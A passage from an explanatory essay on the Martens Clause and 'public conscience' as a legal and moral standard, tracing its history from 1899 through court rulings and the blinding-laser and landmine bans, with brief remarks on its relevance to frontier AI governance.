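# Public conscience as a legal and normative standard for governing frontier AI

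## What is public conscience, and how did it enter the law?

Public conscience is a public's shared judgement about what is right or wrong. The phrase entered international law in 1899, when a peace conference at The Hague put it into a treaty on land warfare. Lawyers call the passage the Martens Clause, after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, the Russian delegate who drafted it. Under the clause, when no treaty rule covers a situation in war, people are still protected by custom, by the principles of humanity (roughly, humane treatment and respect for life and dignity) and by "the dictates of public conscience".

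Public conscience, as the clause uses the term, refers to judgements people make regardless of who would gain, such as that no army may bomb a hospital. It differs from public opinion, which is the sum of individual answers to a question at one time, whatever the reasons behind them. Public opinion would include, for example, a person's opposition to an airport because of the noise over their own house.

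Campaigners have long used the phrase "public conscience" to argue for banning weapons, and people now make similar appeals in arguments about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Treaties, custom and the laws of war

International law has no parliament. It develops only through wide agreement among states, as Ticehurst (1997) points out in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*. Some of that agreement is written in treaties, which bind the states that have consented to them, normally by ratification. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires them to. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*, and it distinguishes customary law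 from habit. For example, governments commonly roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this isn't customary law because they don't believe the law requires it.

The same rule can exist in both treaty and custom. In 1946, for example, the Nuremberg tribunal treated the Hague Regulations of 1907 as a statement of custom. As Distefano and Henry (2015) explain in *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause*, a state that withdraws from a treaty therefore remains bound by any custom with the same content. But a state that objects clearly enough while a custom is forming can avoid being bound by it, and Ticehurst concludes that the military powers that own a weapon can prevent a customary ban on it from forming.

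International humanitarian law limits how warring parties fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Its best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. It governs armed conflict, and this limit will be important when the report turns to civilian technology.

### The Hague, 1899

Martens was a professor of international law at St Petersburg who also worked for the Russian foreign ministry. The brutality of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 convinced him that governments had to write down the laws of war, and he drafted a convention for a conference at Brussels in 1874. According to *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* (2022), an admiring Russian account of his career, the draft applied the laws of war to militias and volunteers as well as armies, provided that they had a responsible commander,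 wore a visible emblem, carried their arms openly and followed those laws themselves. The Brussels delegates could not agree on a binding treaty and settled for a declaration.

Twenty-five years later, the Hague Peace Conference returned to the Brussels text. Tsar Nicholas II had hoped for disarmament, but delegates could not agree on the size of armies and navies or on their budgets, according to *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The laws of land warfare looked more promising, and Martens chaired the commission that dealt with them.

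States disagreed over two of the Brussels articles. One set the conditions for fighters, and the other covered the *levée en masse*, the spontaneous rising of a population against an invader. The dispute centred on villagers who took up arms after the enemy had occupied their district. Large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular riflemen whom an army could execute. Small states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. Hayashi (2008) observes in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity* that the small states were likely to be occupied rather than to occupy others.

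Accounts differ on what Belgium, the leading objector, asked for. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* reports that the Belgian delegate, Édouard Descamps, demanded an explicit right of armed resistance just before the final vote, and that the small states threatened to leave, giving Martens one night to save the conference. The treaty commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, describes nearly the opposite request. According to the ICRC's *Article 62* (2017), the Belgian delegate wanted the treaty to leave these questions unregulated, because a small state needs to be free to defend itself with everything it has, including its population. The ICRC's account is safer because it cites the conference minutes.

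Martens replied that nobody at Brussels had meant to abolish a people's right to defend its country. He then read a declaration into the record, and one paragraph of it became the clause. With that assurance, the sub-commission unanimously adopted both disputed articles. After some argument over making the declaration an article of the treaty, the delegates put it in the preamble.

The compromise worked because it left open whether armed villagers under occupation were lawful combatants. They did not gain that status, but an army could no longer infer from the treaty's silence that it could treat them however it liked. Distefano and Henry go further, arguing that the clause in practice ruled out summary execution of *francs-tireurs*, though the text does not say so explicitly.

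Scholars dispute how much humanitarian purpose lay behind the Martens Clause. The jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 2000 that the clause was a device for breaking a diplomatic deadlock, and that Martens never meant humanity and conscience to be separate sources of law. *The Belgian Martens Clause* (Minai, 2023) uses the conference minutes to challenge this account. Britain supported Belgium while France and the United States stayed out of the dispute, so the split was not simply between large and small states. Minai also sorted the discussion into 1,721 coded passages and found a recurring humanitarian concern, though only 30 passages were coded as attention to humanity, against 47 for compromise and reconciliation. Such counts can show that delegates talked about humanity, but they are weak evidence of why Martens wrote what he did.

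Martens's later conduct fits the deflationary account better, since he ignored the clause in his scholarly writing, including the 1905 edition of his textbook. Hayashi reads the clause as originally covering only the combatant status of resisting civilians and the two articles about it. Giladi argues in *The enactment of irony* (2014) that the clause eventually came to stand for the opposite of its first use. This history doesn't settle what the clause means today, because states have since readopted it many times, for other purposes and in different words.

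### From 1899 to 1977

The most important later version is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers international armed conflicts. The main phrases compare as follows.

| | Hague Convention II (1899) | Additional Protocol I (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | "cases not included in the Regulations" | "cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements" |
| People | "populations and belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" |
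| Custom | "usages established between civilized nations" | "established custom" |
| Humanity | "the laws of humanity" | "the principles of humanity" |
| Conscience | "the requirements of the public conscience" | "the dictates of public conscience" |
| Position | Preamble | Article 1(2) |

Some of these changes modernised the language. The drafters dropped "civilized nations" because it had become an embarrassment by 1977. The change from "requirements" to "dictates" is less significant than it looks, because the authentic 1899 text is in French and uses *exigences*, while "requirements" comes from the official English translation.

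Three other changes in the 1977 text matter more. First, it drops the 1899 clause's opening words, "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", which made the protection sound temporary. Martens's declaration had referred to a future *fully* complete code, but the ICRC suggests that the delegates probably realised nobody could write one. Second, the 1977 text covers gaps in all treaties, not just the one it appears in. Third, it is in an operative article, although the 1973 draft still had it in the preamble. Preambles mostly explain why states are making a treaty, while articles contain what they are agreeing to, so the move raised the clause's legal standing.

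Both versions keep people under "the principles of international law", which come from custom, humanity and conscience, so conscience protects people only indirectly. Additional Protocol II, also of 1977, covers civil wars. It omits custom, and "the human person" remains directly under the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. That wording is bolder, but it appears only in the preamble.

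The clause, with variations, recurs in these treaties:

- the Hague Convention IV of 1907, in the preamble, with the same French text as in 1899;
- the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, in Articles 63, 62, 142 and 158 respectively;
- Additional Protocols I and II of 1977;
- the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, in the preamble;
- the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, in the preamble.

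The ICRC also finds elements of it in the 1925 protocol against gas warfare, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

The clause appears in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, although some encyclopedia entries deny it. It is easy to miss because the conventions have no detailed preamble and the words are near the end, in the articles on denunciation (a state's formal withdrawal from a treaty). A state that withdraws keeps its obligations under the principles of the law of nations that result from usage, "from the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience".

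A 1948 draft of the Geneva Conventions had a plain sentence preserving the other obligations of a state that withdrew. At the 1949 conference, the Finnish delegate called the sentence redundant, Monaco proposed replacing it with something like the Martens Clause, and the delegates accepted the idea despite doubts from France, Britain and the United States. This changed the purpose of the clause again, since in 1899 it had covered questions that the treaty didn't address, and it now covered states that withdrew from a treaty. No state has yet denounced any of the four conventions, so the provision remains untested.

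The Martens Clause has been repeated without agreement on what it means. The ICRC regards the clause as part of customary law but left it out of its large 2005 study of customary humanitarian law. Paulina Rob, in Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (2025), traces the omission to disagreement over the clause's content. Rob would also leave it out of a new edition, arguing that it helps lawyers find and interpret rules rather than setting rules for soldiers to follow.

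### Law, evidence and moral argument

People who invoke public conscience may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

The legal claim is that public conscience is a rule or a source of law, so a practice that offends it can be unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids that practice. The evidence for or against this claim comes from treaty texts, court decisions and the conduct of states. Lawyers disagree sharply about it. The narrowest reading treats public conscience as only a reminder that custom still applies, while the broadest treats it as an independent source of law.

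A different claim is that a survey, resolution or campaign can show what people judge to be wrong. The preamble to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty contains a version of this claim. It stresses "the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity" and credits the United Nations, the ICRC and a coalition of campaigners with efforts to that end. Distefano and Henry conclude that public conscience is more than a matter between governments, although they add that establishing what it holds may still be a matter between governments. Ticehurst is more confident and thinks the dictates of public conscience provide an objective way to determine what natural law (law grounded in right and justice rather than in consent) requires. That works only if there is an agreed way to determine what the public conscience holds, and Ticehurst relies mainly on UN General Assembly resolutions,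 which are voted on by governments.

There is also the moral claim that a public's judgement is a good reason to limit what other people may do, whether or not any law already does so. This claim needs an argument about legitimacy, which neither a treaty nor a poll can provide. Majorities have sincerely condemned interracial marriage, but that gave them no right to forbid it. However, someone about to expose millions of people to danger may owe them a say even if no law requires it.

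Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. If nine in ten people condemned a technology as wrong, that would be strong evidence about public conscience, but it would not by itself make the technology illegal or settle whether the majority should be able to stop the minority.

The phrase "public conscience" appeals to people who want limits on frontier AI because new models arrive faster than states can negotiate treaties, and the states best placed to build them can withhold their consent from any rule. In 1997 Ticehurst described the same problem for weapons, where law that depends on consent lags behind both moral standards and military technology. The Martens Clause offers a precedent for refusing to treat this lag as permission. The ICRC reads it as blocking the inference that whatever no treaty prohibits is allowed, and as confirming that humanitarian law applies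 to new technology. The clause is directly relevant to autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human decision, and the ICRC's online casebook lists them among the cases for it. Because the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict, it does not directly cover a chatbot or a research model in civilian use. Those who call for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public agrees to it are making a moral claim that resembles the clause, and they need grounds for it beyond the treaty text.

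## Does the Martens Clause make public conscience binding?

Even in the law of war, where the Martens Clause undoubtedly applies, lawyers disagree about how much legal force it gives public conscience. Courts have often cited the clause, but no international court has outlawed a weapon solely because public conscience condemned it.

### Four readings and an imaginary weapon

Suppose an army builds a sound weapon that permanently deafens enemy soldiers, and no treaty mentions such weapons. Whether the army may use it could depend on how its lawyers read the Martens Clause.

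On the most cautious reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies alongside treaties. Because the weapon is new, a custom specifically against deafening weapons could hardly exist yet. The lawyers would therefore check the weapon against general customary rules, such as the ban on causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. Under that ban, they would have to decide whether lifelong deafness is materially worse than the military advantage can justify. If the weapon passes the general rules, the army may use it, however many people find it repugnant.

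On a stronger reading, the clause stops states from treating the lack of a written rule as permission. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* (Crawford, 2006) describes the 1899 compromise as meaning that states were not to assume the law was silent on whatever they had failed to write down. Under this reading, an army's lawyers could no longer argue that because states banned poison gas but not sound weapons, they must have meant to allow sound weapons.

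How far this takes them depends on whether they mean a gap in treaties alone or in custom as well. Almost everyone accepts that a gap in a treaty proves little, since custom may fill it. The claim that a gap in both proves nothing either is much bolder. It contradicts the *Lotus* principle, from a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea, that states may do whatever no rule forbids. The German military manual of 1992 nevertheless takes the bolder view. *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (Meron, 2000) records that the manual cites the clause and adds that an act of war isn't necessarily permissible just because neither treaties nor custom expressly prohibit it. But then somebody has to decide what does govern the gap, as Rob points out in Articles of War. The deafening weapon would be neither allowed nor forbidden, so a commander still wouldn't know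 whether to fire it.

Antonio Cassese thought the Martens Clause began as a diplomatic device, but he still gave it a role in interpretation, as does Theodor Meron. In their view, where an existing rule is vague, a court should prefer the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience. "Unnecessary suffering" is vague, so widespread revulsion at deafening people for life could count towards a finding that the weapon causes such suffering.

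The same approach may make custom easier to prove. Custom normally requires general practice as well as *opinio juris*. Nobody has used the deafening weapon yet, so there is little practice, but if most states declared such weapons unlawful, a court might accept those declarations as nearly enough to prove a custom. The public matters here mainly because it influences governments. Meron's example is the war crime of enlisting children, which governments wrote into the statute of the International Criminal Court because public feeling was strong, although state practice supported the rule only weakly.

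The boldest reading makes public conscience a source of law in its own right. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* set out this reading in the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons case. A court that followed it would ask directly whether public conscience condemns the deafening weapon. If so, the weapon would be unlawful, even if no custom prohibited it and the states that owned it had never agreed to give it up.

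### From Krupp to Kupreškić

American judges at Nuremberg used the clause to answer defendants who complained that the Allies had invented the law after the event. In the *Altstötter* case of 1947, they cited it as additional authority for holding that deporting people from occupied territory was already a crime under customary international law.

The best-known passage on the clause comes from the 1948 trial of the industrialist Alfried Krupp and his colleagues. The judges called the preamble containing the clause "much more than a pious declaration". They held that it turned usage, humanity and conscience into "the legal yardstick" for cases that the written rules didn't cover. Shahabuddeen relied on this passage, which seems to support conscience as a source of law. But the judges treated all three standards as a single yardstick, so the passage doesn't settle what happens when conscience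 condemns something that custom allows.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia mostly used the clause more modestly. In *Hadžihasanović*, for example, the prosecution charged commanders with failing to punish crimes by their subordinates. The defence argued that states had deliberately left commanders in civil wars free of such liability, because Additional Protocol I contains rules on command responsibility and Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, does not. In 2002 the judges cited the clause to reject that inference, and found the rule in customary international law. Hayashi calls this the clause's "affirmative" function and regards it as uncontroversial.

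*Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreškić* (2000), a trial over which Cassese presided, went further. One issue was whether customary law forbade reprisals against civilians, as Additional Protocol I does. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. The judges admitted that they could not show widespread and consistent practice. But they reasoned that, because of the Martens Clause, *opinio juris* could play a much greater role than practice in this area, and on that basis they declared the ban customary.

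In the same judgment they rejected the view that humanity and conscience are independent sources of law as "belied by international practice". But they held that judges must at least consult these standards whenever a rule of humanitarian law is not rigorous or precise enough.

The distinction is clear in theory, but the reprisals ruling makes it somewhat harder to maintain. Some states had explicitly denied that such a custom existed. If judges can find a custom despite little practice and open objections, custom no longer depends much on states' agreement. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, and the ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* makes a similar criticism, arguing that the judges were justifying a new norm and not merely identifying an old one. This is especially awkward in a criminal court, since nobody should go to prison for breaking a rule that judges discover afterwards. Hayashi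 knows of no other case in which the tribunal stated the approach so openly, although in several the judges cited the clause where one would expect a discussion of practice.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The states that made submissions had to take a position on the Martens Clause, and their readings covered almost the whole range.

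Russia argued that the clause was obsolete. It was meant to apply until states had written a complete code of the laws of war, which Russia believed they had done in 1949 and 1977. The argument is weak because, as Ticehurst replies, states included the clause in the treaties of both years. Nauru made the same point in a submission on a parallel request from the World Health Organization, saying that the clause "was not an historical aberration".

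Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not by itself make nuclear weapons lawful. But it argued that the Martens Clause did not make them unlawful either, and that anyone who wanted a prohibition had to find one in custom. Britain kept the *Lotus* principle, regarding it as axiomatic that a state could act as it liked unless a treaty or customary rule binding on that state prohibited the act. The United States agreed that custom continued to apply, but denied that the clause could turn public opinion into customary law.

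Australia argued that the proper question was whether nuclear weapons were inconsistent with general principles of humanity. It cited treaties and declarations on human rights and the environment as cumulative evidence that nuclear weapons, given their effects, were no longer compatible with public conscience. It also argued that the standard could change, so a weapon that was acceptable in the past might not be acceptable now. Nauru wanted the judges to consider non-governmental sources, such as draft rules and declarations by qualified people and institutions. One example was a 1989 declaration in which an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms unanimously called the use of nuclear weapons a war crime.

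In an advisory opinion, the ICJ (1996) first looked for a treaty banning nuclear weapons and found none. States had normally outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, but the existing nuclear treaties only limited activities such as testing, possession and deployment.

The judges next considered whether custom banned nuclear weapons. Nobody had used one in war since 1945, but states disagreed about why. Opponents of the weapons attributed this to *opinio juris*, a conviction that the law forbade their use, while the nuclear powers replied that circumstances justifying use had fortunately not arisen. The General Assembly had repeatedly condemned the weapons since 1961, but several of its resolutions drew substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The judges took the resolutions as a sign of deep concern that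 fell short of *opinio juris*. In their view, a still strong adherence to nuclear deterrence was hindering the emergence of a customary ban.

The Martens Clause comes up only after that, when the opinion turns to general humanitarian law, in three places:

- In paragraph 78 the judges set out the two central principles, that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. They then refer to the clause, which they call "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".
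- In paragraph 84 they treat the clause as an expression of custom older than Additional Protocol I. It therefore binds all states, including those that have not joined the protocol.
- In paragraph 87 they describe its continuing existence and applicability as beyond doubt, and take it as "an affirmation" that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

That answers Russia's argument but settles little else. Britain, Russia and the United States, the nuclear powers that the judges quoted, had all expressly accepted that humanitarian law governed nuclear weapons. The judges still had to decide whether that law prohibited their use, and for this they relied on the principles of distinction and unnecessary suffering, without asking what public conscience required. They found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements, yet could not be certain that every use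 would violate them.

The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. Shahabuddeen accepted this wording except for "generally". But the Court could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

Hayashi sees a hint that the Martens Clause had replaced custom as the basis of those two principles. The judges didn't examine state practice in detail, and pointed instead to the wide acceptance of the Hague and Geneva treaties, to the clause and to "elementary considerations of humanity". The Court had reasoned similarly in 1986, when it judged American conduct towards Nicaragua by fundamental principles of humanitarian law. But in both cases the judges described the result as customary law, so it is at least as likely that they said little about practice because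 they thought the rules were obvious.

### Shahabuddeen's case for conscience

Shahabuddeen began with a point the majority had conceded, that the Martens Clause is itself a rule of customary law. If so, he argued, it must set some standard for how states behave, and it is hard to see what that standard could be if the clause only reminds states of rules that exist entirely outside it.

Shahabuddeen also drew support from the clause's wording. People "remain" under the protection of principles derived from humanity and conscience, so those principles must already have existed in 1899. The 1977 version also lists "established custom" separately. Custom can create a customary rule on its own, so it would be odd to require humanity and conscience as well. Shahabuddeen concluded that humanity and conscience could produce legal principles without custom. Meron gives the 1977 wording less weight.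 He suspects that the drafters muddled the clause when they replaced "usages", one ingredient of law, with "established custom", which is already law.

Shahabuddeen also argued from history. After the Hague conference adopted Martens's declaration, Belgium's senior delegate, Auguste Beernaert, announced that he could now vote for the two disputed articles. Custom would have protected the Belgians even without the declaration, so Shahabuddeen inferred that Beernaert expected the declaration to add protection, and noted that no other delegate disagreed.

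This is decent evidence that the clause served a real purpose, but it doesn't prove as much as Shahabuddeen wanted. A promise that nobody could use the treaty's silence against people who resisted an occupier would have addressed Belgium's fears without making conscience a source of law. Diplomats also change their votes in return for reassurance that adds nothing to the law.

Shahabuddeen said judges should determine the public conscience from "sources which speak with authority", above all the General Assembly. He thought its first resolution, adopted unanimously in January 1946, could fairly be read as treating nuclear weapons as unacceptable. The Assembly adopted a document on disarmament by consensus in 1978, and in 1983 it condemned nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason". Shahabuddeen also cited the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties undertook to work towards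 eliminating the weapons. He argued that they could hardly believe destroying civilisation would be unacceptable after disarmament but lawful until then.

Much of this evidence is of the kind the majority had found insufficient, but Shahabuddeen used it to answer a different question. The majority asked whether the resolutions showed that states believed nuclear weapons were already illegal, and the negative votes counted heavily against that. Shahabuddeen needed the resolutions only to show moral condemnation, which does not require *opinio juris* and for which a divided vote is still informative.

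Changing the question helps a good deal, but the evidence is still indirect because it consists of what governments voted for and signed. Governments can condemn a weapon for reasons that have little to do with their citizens' consciences. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also ambiguous. States that defended the legality of nuclear weapons argued that by accepting five nuclear powers, the other parties had accepted that those powers might use the weapons in some circumstances.

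Few judges have gone as far as Shahabuddeen, but Cançado Trindade (2016) took up the idea in his dissent in a later nuclear disarmament case before the Court. He invoked the clause as an expression of humanity and argued for a universal legal conviction that comes from conscience. Law based on that conviction would not be limited to what states consent to.

### Redundant words, vague words

Shahabuddeen's complaint about redundancy deserves an answer because lawyers generally assume that the words of a treaty have some effect. If the clause only preserves custom, the words after "established custom" have none.

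One answer is that treaties often state the obvious as a precaution. Shahabuddeen accepted that the version of the clause in the 1949 Geneva Conventions was mainly a reminder to states that withdraw. Meron adds that such reminders can be worthwhile in war, because armies with a lot at stake are tempted to read the law as narrowly as they can.

Other readings treat the clause as more than a reminder but less than a new source of law, and they still give the disputed words a function. For instance, public conscience can help a court choose between two interpretations of a vague rule. Shahabuddeen replied that humanitarian law would favour the humane interpretation even without the clause. Perhaps it would, but the clause would still be a meaningful instruction even if a good judge would have chosen that interpretation anyway.

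Lawyers distinguish primary rules, which govern conduct, from secondary rules, which govern how to identify, interpret or make the primary ones. For example, "do not bomb hospitals" is a primary rule, while "custom requires practice and *opinio juris*" is a secondary one. Rob argues that every main reading of the Martens Clause makes it secondary, whether as a presumption about silence, as guidance on interpretation and proof, or as a statement of what counts as a source of law. If this is right, Shahabuddeen's opening argument is much weaker, because the clause can be a legal rule without governing conduct.

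Rob rejects the view, held by some writers, that the clause is a minimum standard that directly governs behaviour, arguing that they seldom explain what the standard contains. Either it duplicates existing rules, or it is so abstract that lawyers must derive an open-ended series of more specific rules from it, in which case they are again using it to find law. Rob also notes that, although states put the clause in treaties full of rules of conduct, they usually confined it to the preamble. Where it became an article, it dealt with the treaty's scope or with withdrawal.

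Even if conscience is a source of law, the Martens Clause contains no rule about weapons that deafen soldiers. Somebody has to turn the public's horror at such a weapon into a rule with definite limits. They would have to decide whether the rule covers a weapon that deafens for an hour, or one that deafens only a few of the soldiers it hits, and whether an army could use a deafening weapon to avoid killing them.

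Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, calls public conscience "too vague a concept" to support a separate rule of law, in a passage that Ticehurst quotes, and adds that the idea has attracted little support. Shahabuddeen answers that courts routinely apply broad standards to particular facts. He is right, since judges often decide what counts as "reasonable care", and this shows that vagueness alone doesn't make a standard unusable. But national courts can draw on many earlier decisions about reasonable care, and higher courts can correct their mistakes. Judges have no comparable body of decisions on what public conscience requires, and no agreed list of whom to consult.

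Meron asks whether the clause means the conscience of one warring side, of all of them, or of the United Nations. Slobodan Milošević's harsh measures against the Kosovars had widespread, at least tacit, support in Serbia, and anti-Semitism was popular in much of Europe before the Second World War. Such views may well be public opinion rather than conscience, but then a court needs a test for telling the two apart, and the clause doesn't provide one.

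Smith (2019), in *Challenges in Identifying Binding Martens Clause Rules*, examines the problem through environmental damage in civil wars. Civil war is a natural place to try deriving rules from conscience, since the version of the clause in Additional Protocol II omits custom. Smith is sympathetic to the project and thinks the clause could turn popular sentiment into new forms of protection, but finds it difficult to derive binding rules this way and concludes that doing so would push at the boundaries of international law. So even a supporter of the idea does not treat it as something courts can already apply in the ordinary way.

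### Can the owners of a weapon block a ban?

Probably the best argument for giving conscience legal force is that relying on custom alone looks unfair. The United States told the Court that custom on nuclear weapons "could not be created over the objection of the nuclear States", because their interests were the most affected. The idea goes back to the Court's 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, which looked for practice that included the specially affected states. An ordinary objector exempts only itself from a rule, but if enough specially affected states object, the rule never forms.

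Ticehurst objects that this lets the strongest military powers write the law, while the rest of the world passes resolutions that do not bind them. He sees the Martens Clause as the remedy because it gives smaller states and individuals a way to influence the law without the consent of the powers that own the weapons.

This complaint is serious, and it doesn't depend on the Martens Clause. A weapon can affect states that don't own it. Nauru, for instance, argued that the law of neutrality applied to damage that a weapon caused across a border in a neutral state. If fallout counts, many of the states most affected by nuclear weapons have none. The Court did not explicitly adopt the American argument. It found states "profoundly divided" over the meaning of half a century without nuclear war, and that was enough to defeat the claim of a customary ban.

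But although the unfairness of a rule is a reason to change it, it doesn't show that states have done so. The nuclear powers accepted versions of the clause in treaties, but it is hard to believe they agreed to let a court outlaw their most important weapons by consulting public conscience. Shahabuddeen would reply that they agreed to a standard and must accept its consequences, even unwelcome ones. That reply would be more convincing if states had ever treated the clause that way. Hayashi observes that on the most radical view of the clause, states would lose all control of humanitarian law, which helps explain why they have been reluctant to accept that view.

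The case for conscience as an independent source of law is currently weak. It rests mainly on dissenting opinions and on a passage from 1948 that can be read more narrowly, and the judges in *Kupreškić* rejected it outright. There is much better support for using conscience to interpret vague rules, and for refusing to treat a treaty's silence as permission. Meron thinks that humanity and conscience cannot outlaw a weapon by themselves except in extreme cases, and he prefers to rely on accepted principles such as distinction and proportionality. He and Greenwood both think the clause can still help persuade states to ban a weapon by treaty.

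## Has public conscience ever brought about a weapons ban?

Public conscience may persuade governments to ban a weapon by treaty, even if it cannot outlaw one in court. In a 2018 passage quoted by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, the ICRC credits humanity and public conscience with having "triggered the negotiation of specific treaties" on weapons. The best candidates are the bans on blinding lasers (1995), anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). People appealed to conscience in all four campaigns. But governments usually have several reasons for giving up a weapon, and the ICRC pressed for these bans, so it is not a neutral judge of what caused them.

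### Blinding lasers

A low-energy laser can blind a soldier in a fraction of a second because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. Armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s some were also developing lasers to aim at people's eyes.

*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Doswald-Beck (1996), the ICRC lawyer who worked on the issue, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states blocked the wording, she writes, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

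The ICRC then held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. The experts first asked whether anyone was likely to manufacture these weapons and whether they would really blind people. They then studied the medical effects, and later compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The last meeting drew 37 officials from 22 countries, all attending in a personal capacity. They disagreed over whether existing law forbade blinding lasers, but a large majority wanted a specific treaty rule.

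Conscience came up explicitly at that April 1991 meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts that Doswald-Beck urged the participants to take particular account of the Martens Clause. Another participant took "public conscience" to mean "what is seen as inhumane or socially unacceptable". The experts had evidence about injuries, including the psychological effects of sudden blindness, but not about public opinion, so they were judging for themselves what the public would find unacceptable.

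Governments were hard to interest in a laser ban. Many officials accepted that weapons should spare civilians, but struggled with the idea of limiting harm to enemy soldiers. The CCW's first review conference, due in 1995, was supposed to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to make room for anything else. The conference was also likely to work by consensus, so a few opponents could have blocked a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one and only the United States opposed it outright. The American delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

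The ICRC had meanwhile published a brochure with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It appealed to "the conscience of humanity" to outlaw deliberate blinding before there were many victims. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign, but the wider public paid little attention. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all backed a ban, but each took up lasers while discussing landmines.

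In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to order a rifle-mounted laser, the LCMS, that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed that such weapons would not exist for decades, if ever.

American policy changed within a few months. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. The Army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million production contract for the LCMS on 31 August, as Peters (1996) reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons*. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty. It cancelled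 the LCMS five weeks later. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the change by saying that blinding "seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with" and that the military had "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. His statement is probably the best single piece of evidence on what caused the ban, and it supports both the moral explanation and the military one.

The delegates in Vienna settled the text in about ten days and adopted Protocol IV by consensus on 13 October 1995. The protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other uses in combat. The ICRC had proposed a broader ban on blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Britain and the United States worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges,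 so states promised only to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding when using lasers in general. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected, arguing that this would need verification.

The protocol also exempts incidental blinding by lasers "used against optical equipment". Campaigners saw this as a serious loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact but blinds the user. Doswald-Beck replies that such blinding would be deliberate, so the exemption would not cover it.

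The protocol's articles on lasers don't mention conscience, although the preamble to its parent treaty, the CCW, does. A European Parliament resolution used the language of the Martens Clause, calling blinding as a method of warfare contrary to "the dictates of the public conscience". *Precedent for Preemption* dates the resolution to June 1995, which would make it part of the pressure on governments. But Doswald-Beck's notes date it to 16 November, a month after states adopted the protocol.

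According to Doswald-Beck, states had last banned a weapon before its first use in battle in 1868, when they outlawed exploding bullets. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have since joined the protocol. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, because no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict.

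### Anti-personnel mines

The Vienna conference failed at its main task of tightening the rules on mines. Nearly 70 non-governmental organisations followed the proceedings, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. An anti-personnel mine can still explode when someone steps on it years after a war has ended. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition formed in 1992, argued that this made the weapon intolerable. They relied mainly on casualty figures and the experience of surgeons and survivors.

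Canada invited governments that wanted a total ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no single objector could block it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Its preamble stresses the role of public conscience "as evidenced by the call for a total ban of anti-personnel mines". This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the campaigners who appealed to public conscience had also organised much of the call.

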